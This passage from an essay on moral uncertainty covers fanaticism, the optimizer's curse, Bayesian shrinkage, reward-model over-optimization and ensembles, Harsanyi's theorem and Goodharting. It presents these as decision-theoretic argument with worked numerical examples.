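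Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is highly plausible compared with the alternatives. Besides turning down attractive trades like these, those who reject it must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. The capped agent is inconsistent. It prefers a 2 percent chance of 100 (worth 1.52 on the curve) to a certain 1 (worth 1.00), but if every score is a hundred times larger, it prefers the certain 100 (worth 76) to a 2 percent chance of 10,000 (worth 2). An agent that ignores every chance below one in a million is too sensitive, since a minute change in probability can make it ignore an overwhelming consideration.

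Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Suppose the capped agent applies its curve to the total value of everything that ever happens. If that total is 0 before it acts, it prefers the 2 percent chance of adding 100 to a certain gain of 1. If historians then discovered that life in ancient Egypt had contributed 300 units of value, the agent would be so near the cap that it would switch to the certain gain. It would therefore need to research ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. MacAskill and colleagues mention this odd dependence on the past as a problem for bounded theories generally. An agent could avoid it by applying the cap only to the difference it makes, but it would then face Forethought's objection to such views.

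Wilkinson's last cost of rejecting fanaticism concerns information. An agent that rejects it may know that it would rank two options the same way whatever it learned about some distant civilisation, and yet not rank them that way beforehand. It is hard to see why the agent should have to wait for information when it already knows what conclusion it will draw.

### Replies to the case for fanaticism

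The arguments for fanaticism also have weaknesses. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines Wilkinson's argument about distant civilisations and Beckstead and Thomas's argument that rejecting fanaticism makes choices depend strangely on space and time. It shows that the principles behind such arguments contradict one another when gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Defenders can restrict the principles to finite gambles, but a principle's failure in infinite cases may cast doubt on the original reasons for believing it. This objection doesn't apply to the series of trades, because it has finitely many steps and needs only transitivity and a willingness to accept slightly more risk for a much larger reward.

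Infinite gambles also cause trouble for fanatics directly. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2 if the first tails comes on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The expected prize is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. An agent that maximizes expected value will therefore want to exchange whatever it wins for another game, even for a fee. Before it starts, it can foresee paying to replace one game with another just like it. An agent's beliefs have the same structure if each successive amplification of a theory has twice the stakes of the last and gets half the credence.

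Completely rejecting fanaticism is just as hard. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that no one can satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions in full generality without giving up very weak principles, one of which forbids circular preferences. A version with value hypotheses shows how the circle arises. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to a thousand hypotheses and always prefers to gain 1 point on 999 of them, however much it loses on the other one. It therefore accepts a trade that subtracts 999 points on the first hypothesis and adds 1 point on each of the others. It then accepts a similar trade at the expense of the second hypothesis, then the third, and so on through all thousand. By the end, every hypothesis has gained 999 points and lost 999, so the agent is back where it started after a thousand trades that each seemed like an improvement.

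An agent without circular preferences can't prefer every one of these trades. So at some point, a hypothesis with a credence of one in a thousand must be able to prevent the agent from preferring a trade that is a gain on all the other hypotheses. Tarsney favours a middle position that doesn't require agents to be either fanatical or anti-fanatical, and lets them leave some of these comparisons unsettled.

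## The optimizer's curse over value hypotheses

The examples so far have used exact scores, exchange rates and credences. A real agent has to estimate them, and it is more likely to choose an option if it has overestimated that option's value. As a result, the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) introduced the term *optimizer's curse* for this tendency in a paper on decision analysis.

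The curse occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In Smith and Winkler's example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate will on average get 0.85 less than estimated. With ten such options, the highest estimate averages 1.54.

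The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ, because the option chosen is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the shortfall look too small. The table includes the figures from their 2007 correction.

| Gap between true values | Shortfall, 2006 paper | Shortfall, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
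|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In all these cases the agent is right to choose the highest estimate, since it has nothing better to go on. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise writes that the curse lies in expecting too much from a decision that may itself be good. But when some estimates are much less reliable than others, an agent can predictably pick the wrong option, as a commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* notes, citing a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu.

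### A reliable compromise against speculative options

An agent can wrongly reject a compromise between value hypotheses in this way. Suppose it knows that the compromise has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5. It also has ten speculative options that are all truly worth 0, and it estimates their worth with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54 and exceeds 0.5 about 97.5 percent of the time. So the agent nearly always rejects the compromise, and loses 0.5 each time it does.

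The compromise would lose only 31 percent of the time against one speculative option and 67 percent of the time against three. It would have to be worth about 1.5 to win half the time against ten. An agent therefore becomes less likely to hedge as it thinks of additional speculative options, even if none of them is any good.

The example assumes that the agent can estimate the value of the compromise more accurately than the value of the other options. That is plausible if the compromise resembles things people have already tried, as when a donor splits her money between two established charities. But a compromise such as a society that is both very blissful and very wise is at least as speculative as a society designed for bliss alone, and the agent may overestimate its value just as badly.

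### Where the errors enter

Each value hypothesis adds p × w × s(a) to the expected choiceworthiness of option a. Here p is the agent's credence in the hypothesis, s(a) is the option's score in the hypothesis's own units, and w is the exchange rate that converts those units to a common scale, which sets the hypothesis's stakes. The agent can be wrong about any of the three.

An error in s(a) affects one option. For example, the agent may be sure that only happiness matters and still misjudge how happy a policy would make people. Each new option brings its own error, so the largest error grows as the search widens. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error is harmless if it is the same for every option.

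An error in w changes the estimated value of each option in proportion to the option's score under that hypothesis. If the agent sets the stakes of a hypothesis three times too high, it overrates the option that scores highest under that hypothesis by far more than an option that scores near zero. The number of such errors grows with the number of hypotheses the agent considers, not the number of options.

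A credence is wrong here if it differs from what the agent's evidence and arguments support. Since credences sum to one, overrating one hypothesis means underrating others. The same error matters more when the stakes are higher. Suppose a hypothesis deserves a credence of 1 in 10,000 and scores one option at 10,000, so that it should add 1 to that option's expected value. If the agent's credence is too high by a tenth of a percentage point, the hypothesis adds 11 instead, an excess of 10. If the hypothesis's top score were 10, the same error would add at most 0.01. This problem is separate from fanaticism, in which a tiny but accurate credence decides the choice, but it makes fanaticism worse because hardly anyone can tell a credence of 1 in 10,000 from one of 11 in 10,000.

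### Which hypothesis gains

Selecting the highest estimate does not in itself favour any single hypothesis. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally between H1 and H2, and ten options all have a true value of 0 on both. If the estimated scores on each hypothesis have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winning option appears to score about 1.1 on each. The agent believes this option is a good compromise, but it has overestimated the option's value on both hypotheses.

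The curse can even favour hedging. Suppose the agent has ten more options with known scores of 0 on H2 and uncertain scores on H1. At even credences, the highest estimated value among these ten averages 0.77, compared with 1.09 among the first ten. An agent choosing among all twenty will usually pick an option that seems good on both hypotheses, because errors in both scores can inflate its estimated value.

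Suppose H2 is much harder to apply than H1, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 3 while those on H1 stay at 1. Among the first ten options, the winner now appears to score about 4.4 on H2 and only 0.5 on H1, so H2 supplies 90 percent of its estimated value. The agent will usually choose the same option as someone certain of H2, even though both hypotheses have equal credence and the options don't actually differ in value on either. For the same reason, hypotheses about the distant future or unfamiliar kinds of mind are likely to influence the choice more than hypotheses about, say, the health of people alive today.

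Errors about stakes can produce one-sided action more directly. Suppose an agent has ten equally likely hypotheses with equal stakes. For each hypothesis, there is a narrow option that scores 10 on it and 0 on the other nine, so each narrow option has an expected value of 1. A compromise option scores 8 on all ten, so its expected value is 8. The agent estimates the stakes of each hypothesis independently, setting them ten times too high with probability 1/11 and ten times too low with probability 10/11. These estimates are unbiased, since 10 × 1/11 + 0.1 × 10/11 = 1. But 39 percent of the time, the agent overestimates the stakes of exactly one hypothesis. The narrow option for that hypothesis then appears to be worth 10 and the compromise only 8.72, so the agent picks the narrow option, even though its true expected value is an eighth of the compromise's.

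### Shrinking the estimates

The standard reply is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the agent should have a view about how much options of this kind usually differ, called a *prior*. Suppose it expects true values to be normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation τ, and its estimates have normal errors with standard deviation σ. The expected true value of an option, given its estimate, is

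m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

This *shrinks* each estimate toward the prior mean, and shrinks unreliable estimates more. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 3 with a standard error of 3 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 1 with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8, so the second option now ranks higher.

Shrinkage does not always lead the agent to choose the compromise. If the ten speculative options are all worth 0 and the agent knows that such options never differ, it shrinks all ten estimates to 0 and chooses the compromise at 0.5. But suppose their true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best of the ten estimates then averages 2.18, because real differences add to the errors. The agent halves this estimate, giving an average of 1.09, which matches the option's average true value. The best shrunken estimate exceeds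 0.5 in 94 percent of cases, and the agent is then right to choose the speculative option. The average shrunken value of the best option falls below 0.5 only if the true values have a standard deviation of less than about 0.62.

If each option's shrunken estimate equals its expected true value given all the estimates, this remains true of whichever option the estimates lead the agent to choose, so the winner's estimate needs no further correction for having won. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for companies that test many product changes and launch the successful ones. The paper also describes an exception, in which a company tests one change repeatedly, keeps only the favourable tests, and so needs a separate correction. Someone who thinks through the same moral argument many times and remembers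 only the occasions when it seemed convincing is in a similar position.

Shrinkage corrects overestimates, but it can also produce one-sided action. If the true scores on both hypotheses vary with a standard deviation of 1, the earlier agent, whose errors are three times as large on H2 as on H1, should halve its H1 estimates and divide its H2 estimates by ten. H1 then supplies about 83 percent of the winning option's expected value. Before shrinkage, the agent mostly followed H2. It now mostly follows H1, which it understands better, even though its credences in the two are still equal. This is the right choice under MEC given what the agent knows, although it may look like neglect of H2.

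### When the prior is wrong

The correction depends on an accurate prior. Suppose the ten speculative options are all worth 0, but the agent wrongly believes that the values of such options vary with a standard deviation of 1. It therefore halves its estimates, but the highest still averages 0.77. The compromise now loses 82 percent of the time, down from 97.5 percent.

A prior that is too sceptical causes the opposite mistake. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1 but the agent assumes 0.5, it divides its estimates by five. The highest estimate then averages 0.44, and the agent chooses the compromise about two-thirds of the time, although the option with the highest estimate is worth 1.09 on average.

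Mudd and colleagues tried to make shrinkage less sensitive to the prior by letting its strength vary from one experiment to the next. They tested this on 167 experiments at Meta, each run twice. Without shrinkage, the average error was 1.280, in thousandths of the measured effect. Ordinary shrinkage cut it to 1.121, and the adaptive version cut it by about a fifth, to 1.012. In simulations, the adaptive version also did better than no shrinkage when the prior had the wrong mean or when the true effects had heavier tails than the prior assumed.

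These results are encouraging for a company that has run many experiments and can repeat them. Nobody has a comparable record for value hypotheses. An agent can check how many people a vaccine saved, but it can't repeat a choice and observe how choiceworthy it was. Its prior about the scores a moral theory would give to strange new options has to come largely from intuition, as do the estimates that the prior is meant to correct.

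### Errors that every hypothesis shares

Shrinkage also assumes that the errors scatter around the truth. Like cautious planning, it gives no protection if the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's set. If all the hypotheses wrongly ignore insect welfare, the agent can calculate perfectly and still choose a plan that is terrible for insects.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same problem for several automated judges that score the same answers. If J judges each have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their mean score has variance

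σ² × ( 1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J )

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and ten judges reduce the variance to a tenth of its original value. If ρ is 0.5, ten judges reduce it only to 0.55 of that value, and no number of judges can reduce it below 0.5. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal the error they share. If each answer's true quality were higher by some amount h, which can differ between answers, and every judge's error on that answer were lower by the same h, the scores would not change. We therefore cannot use the scores to distinguish the two cases. The same argument applies to value hypotheses. If they all overrate a kind of option for the same reason, we cannot distinguish their agreement from that of hypotheses that are right.

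An agent can reserve some credence for hypotheses it hasn't thought of, but it has to decide what scores its options get under them. If it gives every option the same score, the ranking under MEC doesn't change. If it assumes that unfamiliar options would get very low scores, it will become more cautious, but it has no evidence for that assumption.

An outside check is more useful, but only if it is good. Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in a single external measure of quality can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges. In theory, using two measures with independent errors solves this. When Afrin and Shihab compared two separate models as external measures, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. Questions about value are open-ended, so the second result is discouraging for anyone hoping to check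 one set of moral judgements against another.

### Errors with heavy tails

With normal errors and a normal prior, the agent shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so a higher estimate always means a higher expected value. That stops being true if large errors are common enough. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1 and errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. An option with an estimate of 3 is then worth about 1.0 on average, but one with an estimate of 20 is worth only about 0.2, because an estimate that high is almost certainly the result of a large error. An agent that assumed normal errors with the same variance would value the options at 0.75 and 5, and wrongly choose the second.

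*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a counterpart to Kwa and colleagues' result, assuming that true values have an upper limit and that errors are independent of them. The result applies to *best-of-n* selection, in which a system generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest estimate. As before, increasing n keeps helping if the errors are normal, but eventually gives no improvement over the ordinary average if their tails are heavy. Gui and colleagues add an intermediate case, exponential tails, in which the winner's average true value levels off between the ordinary average and the upper limit.

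Some errors make picking the option with the highest estimate worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues show that, even with normally distributed errors, the chosen option ends up below average if the errors are largest for the worst options. They simulated six such cases with up to 512 candidates, and in four of them the chosen option's true value rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. In one failing case, the estimates still ranked the options with an accuracy of 0.83. Value hypotheses could have errors like these, because the options hardest to score tend to be those least like anything that exists, and many of those may be bad.

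A Bayesian agent that knows the distribution of its errors can correct for these effects. But the correction depends on the distribution's extreme tail, where the agent has the least data. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, errors with 30 degrees of freedom caused no decline with up to 512 candidates, although the theory implies that they eventually will as candidates are added.

### Over-optimization of reward models

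Learned reward models give the best evidence of how much the curse matters in practice, because researchers can sometimes measure true quality separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model can be accurate on average over its training comparisons while optimization concentrates on the outputs it overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model produces three answers with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly, and its only serious mistake is giving the rare answer the highest score. With best-of-n selection, the average quality rises from 0.74 for n = 1 to 0.84 for n = 5, then falls to 0.81 for n = 10 and 0.47 for n = 100, because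 the rare answer becomes more likely to be among the candidates.

Researchers call this rise and fall *over-optimization*. In the classic study, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed reward model to stand in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model to score well on an imitation. As the language model moved further from its original behaviour, its score from the fixed model first rose and then fell.

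In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with larger models and varied the amount of training data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to measure true reward, and trained imitations of it with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each imitation, they tried best-of-n selection with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true reward. This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest imitation, this formula had an R² of 0.992, although the plain logarithm fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990.

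The square root of the logarithm grows very slowly, rising by only 40 percent when the number of comparisons increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. Aouad and colleagues' theory, which assumes normally distributed rewards, implies that the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Searching more widely than the data support adds nothing and risks over-optimization. If something similar holds for value hypotheses, an agent with few reliable moral judgements to learn from should not search very widely.

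The decline can be sharp. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chose among candidate answers. Its scores kept rising as n increased, but true success peaked near n = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by n = 2,048. When a verifier that executed the answers chose instead, success kept rising and reached 0.83.

Gui and colleagues found that such failures were uncommon in a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the top-scoring eighth of answers were worse than average, and all six involved writing code. One of these models improved results up to n = 2 and then lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others made results worse as soon as they had more than one answer to choose from, with losses of 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points. The model that lost 7.6 points had 340 billion parameters, so large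 models can fail this way too.

They also tried limiting the search. Using half of the data, they chose a maximum n for each pair whose top scores looked unreliable, then tested that limit on the other half. This raised correctness by 9.2 points in the six bad pairs and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. The method requires knowing which answers are correct, which tests can establish for programming problems but not for moral questions. The other 59 pairs might still fail in a wider search, since none had more than 32 answers per prompt and the verifier in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* failed only after 512 candidates.

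### Ensembles of reward models

One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If each model makes different mistakes, the others are unlikely to overrate an answer that one overrates. Optimizing the mean score is equivalent to MEC with equal credences, and optimizing the lowest score is the worst-case rule. But the models all estimate the same thing, so disagreement between them is a sign of error. Two moral theories can conflict even when both are applied correctly, and averaging them does not bring the result closer to either theory's valuation.

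Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace three ways of combining scores to Coste and colleagues (2024): the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. They show that one formula covers all of them:

combined score = −β × log( average of e^(−r/β) )

Here r is each model's score and β sets how cautious the rule is. The result approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks toward zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean.

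The variance penalty is reasonable when the models' scores are spread symmetrically, but not when a small minority of models score an answer far below the rest. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 10 and two score it at 0. The mean is 8 and the variance is 16. With β = 0.5, the full formula gives 0.8, but the variance penalty gives −8, which is lower than any model's score.

Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduced over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues soon reached similar conclusions, but also found that models in an ensemble can share the same faults, and that using the lowest score can work less well than using the mean if the ensemble is small or its models are too alike. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds caution into training itself by fitting several language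 models to different parts of the data, treating each as an implicit reward model, and optimizing the lowest of their rewards.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study training that maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. As this penalty weakens, the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially. They prove that if the reward models in an ensemble are independent and right on average, training on the mean of n of them approaches the result of training on the true reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. If the models share a bias, training approaches the best policy for the biased reward instead, and adding models doesn't help.

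Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly. Five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and an exact check determined whether the chosen answer was right. The small model that wrote the answers solved only about 3 percent of problems in a single attempt.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean of five judges | 10.0% |
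| Lowest score | 10.8% |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |

The differences between these rules were too small to distinguish from chance. Compared with the average single judge, using five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how far the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32, but even the best rules chose a correct answer in fewer than a third of those problems. This test covered only selection, on one task with a weak model. Afrin and Shihab also ran a small training experiment, but three runs per method were too few to show whether their approach helped.

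## Whether one-sided action under uncertainty is a mistake

Better estimates don't eliminate one-sided action. A donor could know every score exactly, have well-judged credences of 51 and 49 percent, and still give all her money to one charity because she follows MEC. Whether she is making a mistake depends on whether MEC is the right rule, and the case for it has three premises. The first is that an agent should treat uncertainty about value the same way as uncertainty about facts. The second is that the hypotheses share a unit, so we can add their scores. The third is that an agent should be neutral about risks to value, so an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth as much as a certain 5. If all three are true, one-sided action is the best bet.

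### Uncertainty about value and uncertainty about facts

*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) defends the first premise. People are uncertain about biology, elections and the weather, but nobody thinks each subject needs its own decision theory. An exception for morality would be arbitrary unless something about moral claims justified it.

Moral uncertainty might differ from empirical uncertainty because moral truths, if there are any, could not have been otherwise. If utilitarianism is false, it never had a chance of being true, whereas a coin could land either way. MacAskill and Ord reply that the thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that wins $10 if the digit is a 7.

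They also describe a diner who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt had to be treated differently, she might need a lot of effort to find out which kind she had before she could order dinner.

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson think that people ought to do what the true moral theory requires, whatever their moral credences. Harman's example is a member of a Mafia family who is certain that he must kill innocent people for the family's sake. His certainty doesn't seem to excuse him, whereas an honest mistake about the facts might. But this view doesn't help a critic of one-sided action, because it implies that acting entirely on one hypothesis is right if that hypothesis is true, and that a compromise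 is wrong whenever the true hypothesis forbids it. It also gives no guidance to someone who doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

Weatherson also tests the premise with a case about self-interest. Bob could visit an art gallery on his way home without giving up anything. He knows he won't enjoy the art, but he gives a little credence to the view that appreciating beauty makes a life go better. MEC implies that he should go in, but Weatherson thinks he makes no mistake by walking past. MacAskill and Ord reply that the visit would always take time Bob could use for something else. They think that if he had to choose between two equally long routes home, he should take the one that passes great architecture.

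Their own example is Rebecca, who is evenly split between valuing pleasure and valuing self-realization. She can live for pleasure, live for study, or take a middle path on which she gives up only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path is clearly the right choice, but this shows only that people accept hedging when they lose very little by it, as when Susan split the vial. If the middle path offered 45 percent of the pleasure and 45 percent of the self-realization, MEC would rank it below both extremes, and it is much less obvious that Rebecca should agree with that ranking.

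### Common units

Kaczmarek and colleagues think the analogy with ordinary uncertainty fails at the second premise. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars and a football coach every play in points, but moral theories may have no such shared scale. An absolutist theory divides acts into permitted and forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. Makins adds that some moral views don't score options at all. For example, the Ten Commandments forbid coveting a neighbour's wife but don't imply that doing so has a value of −50.

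MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are easy. For example, ordinary utilitarianism and a version that ignores Richard Nixon's wellbeing agree about the value of everyone else's, so we can use that value as the common unit. They accept that other pairs, perhaps including average and total utilitarianism, have no plausible exchange rate, and they defend MEC only where one exists. This restriction is serious because one-sided action matters most when hypotheses disagree deeply, and the easy pairs agree about nearly everything.

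Their discussion of Peter Singer's argument for giving to the poor shows how someone might estimate a harder exchange rate. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. By common-sense standards, it would be wrong to let a child drown to save that much money, and they think it would still be wrong if the child had only a one-in-ten chance of drowning. If Singer is right that failing to give is as bad as walking past the child, then failing to give is at least ten times as serious as giving needlessly. At a one-in-a-hundred chance the intuition is less clear, so the ratio may be less than a hundred. On these rough figures, someone with at least 10 percent credence in Singer's view should give just as a convinced follower would, even if she is 90 percent sure that she owes nothing. Someone with less than 1 percent credence may keep the money. Between 1 and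 10 percent, the answer depends on the exact ratio, which nobody knows.

### Risk aversion about value

MacAskill and Ord don't argue for the third premise. They say that anyone who accepts Buchak's risk-weighted theory for uncertainty about facts should accept it for uncertainty about morality too. An agent could therefore agree with everything they argue for and still hedge more than MEC allows.

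The main argument for risk neutrality comes from how one defines the scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, derive each hypothesis's scores from its ranking of gambles. Suppose that, according to H1, saving 40 people for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of saving 100 or none. If saving nobody scores 0 and saving 100 scores 10, then saving 40 scores 5. The scores already include H1's risk aversion about lives, so an agent that was also risk-averse about the scores would be more cautious than H1 recommends.

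Suppose an agent is certain of H1 but maximizes the average square root of the score. It prefers a guaranteed score of 20 to an even chance of 10 or 31, although the gamble's average score is 20.5. The agent knowingly chooses the worse option according to the only hypothesis it believes.

To avoid this, the agent could work out each option's expected score on each hypothesis and only then take square roots. If it were certain of H1, it would then do exactly what H1 recommends, and it would be cautious only about which hypothesis is true. But it would treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about facts, which the first premise rules out. *Decision under normative uncertainty* (2022) shows that even "maximize expected value" is ambiguous when an agent is unsure about both morality and facts. The rule has ex-ante, ex-post and hybrid versions, which can recommend different choices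 and attitudes to risk and agree only under a particular condition.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows how little room there is for other rules. Harsanyi was writing about people and society, but the mathematics also works for value hypotheses. It requires each hypothesis's ranking, and the agent's overall ranking, to satisfy four conditions from expected utility theory:

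- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a lottery that gives A or some third option is better than the same lottery with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then a high enough chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than B, and a low enough chance is worse than B.

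The theorem also requires *unanimity*, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls Ex-Ante Pareto. If an option is at least as good as another on every hypothesis, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also strictly better on one, it is strictly better overall. Given all this, and fixed credences, the overall value of an option a must be a weighted sum

V(a) = w₁ × s₁(a) + w₂ × s₂(a) + … + wₙ × sₙ(a)

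where s₁(a) is the option's expected score on H1 and every weight is positive.

With two hypotheses, the graph used earlier for the Pareto frontier shows why. A coin toss between two options lies halfway along the line joining them, because its expected score on each hypothesis is the average of the two options' scores. If two options are equally good overall, Independence implies that any lottery between them is equally good too, so options of equal value form straight lines. Independence also makes these lines parallel, and unanimity makes them slope downward. Such a ranking orders options by a weighted sum of their scores on the two hypotheses, and the slope of the lines gives the ratio of the weights.

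The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Under MEC, each weight is a credence multiplied by an exchange rate. An agent with 10 percent credence in H1 could give it 90 percent of the weight and still satisfy every condition. Its choices would match those of MEC with one point on H1 worth 81 points on H2. So the theorem supports adding up the scores, but not any particular exchange rate.

In the running example, A scores 10 on H1 and 0 on H2, B scores the reverse, and the lowered C scores 4 on both. Suppose an agent hedges more than expected value maximization would, by preferring C to both A and B. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 on each hypothesis, so by unanimity the toss is better than C. It must then also be better than both A and B. But Independence implies that a toss between two options can't be better than both of them, so the agent has to give up at least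 one of the conditions used in this argument. The table shows one condition that each of several rules breaks.

| Rule | A condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Worst case across hypotheses, using expected scores | Independence |
| Worst case after the coin lands | Unanimity |
| Capping the score of every outcome | Unanimity |
| Buchak's risk-weighted rule | Independence |
| Nash bargaining between hypotheses | Independence |
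| My Favourite Theory | Unanimity |
| My Favourite Theory, with the next favourite breaking ties | Continuity |
| My Favourite Option | Transitivity |

My Favourite Theory comes close to satisfying the theorem's conditions, since it is a weighted sum with all the weight on one hypothesis. It breaks unanimity only when two options are equally good on the favourite hypothesis but not on another. Letting the next favourite break such ties restores unanimity, but then the smallest gain on the favourite outweighs any loss on the others, which violates Continuity.

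Under *My Favourite Option*, an agent chooses the option most likely to be permissible. MacAskill and Ord show that this can make the agent's choices cyclical. In their example, Ursula has almost equal credence in three hypotheses, which rank four options as follows.

| Hypothesis | Credence | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 33% | A, A′, C, B |
| H2 | 33% | C, B, A, A′ |
| H3 | 34% | B, A, A′, C |

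Ursula starts with A. She swaps it for B, which is better on H2 and H3, then B for C, which is better on H1 and H2, and then C for A′, which is better on H1 and H3. A′ is worse than A on all three hypotheses.

Rules that rescale each hypothesis's values before adding them use a weighted sum in each choice, but the weights can change from one choice to the next. Gustafsson shows that one of these rules, variance normalization, can, like My Favourite Theory, prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expectation on every hypothesis than some alternative series.

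Breaking one of the conditions isn't always a mistake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that any genuine rival to MEC must violate an axiom of expected utility theory, and they don't treat the violation as an objection in itself. Completeness is probably the easiest condition to doubt. Suppose one hypothesis values only beauty and another only welfare. An agent may find that neither a particular gain in beauty nor a particular gain in welfare is better, and that this remains true when the gain in beauty is made slightly larger. The two original options then can't be equally good, since a small improvement to one would have made it better. Such an agent may be free to choose either option, or something in between, but incompleteness doesn't require it to hedge. Richard Bradley notes that when theorists weaken the rationality conditions in Harsanyi's theorem, they still arrive at a utilitarian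 sum or some generalization of it.

### An agreement made in advance

The robot from the earlier section has 50.1 percent credence in the left-hand reward, so it goes left and stays there forever. This looks like a clear case of Goodharting, which means optimizing a stand-in for a goal so hard that the goal itself suffers. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) argues that even someone who wanted the right-hand reward could endorse the robot's policy if asked early enough.

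Suppose each reward has an advocate, and neither advocate knows the credences yet. They know that the two rewards are never available on the same square, and that each is equally likely to have the higher credence. If the robot pursues the likelier reward, each advocate has an even chance of getting all of its next 1,000 turns, so she expects 500. If it shuttles between the rewards, each gets only 250, because the robot spends half its time in the middle. Even a single crossing wastes a turn and lowers their average to 499.5. Both advocates should therefore agree to let the robot pursue the likelier reward.

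Armstrong acknowledges that backing the less likely reward, or choosing one at random, would be just as good for both advocates in advance. Their agreement is therefore a reason to commit to one reward, but it doesn't determine which. Accurate credences can be a reason to choose the more likely one, since among many robots with credences of 60 and 40 percent, that reward should be the true one 60 percent of the time.

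The agreement is also weaker for money than for the robot's time. The robot does better by committing only because it loses a turn when it crosses. Jane loses nothing by dividing her fortune, so an advocate for soup kitchens would be indifferent in advance between an even split and giving everything to the more likely cause. In her case, the argument shows only that one-sided action is no worse than splitting. In other cases the advocates would insist on a compromise. For example, they would choose the original C, which scores 8 on both hypotheses, over an even chance of 10 or 0. But they would accept the hostile squares, worth 1.5 to the winner and −0.1 to the loser, because the average of 0.7 is higher than the 0.6 they could expect from the shared squares.

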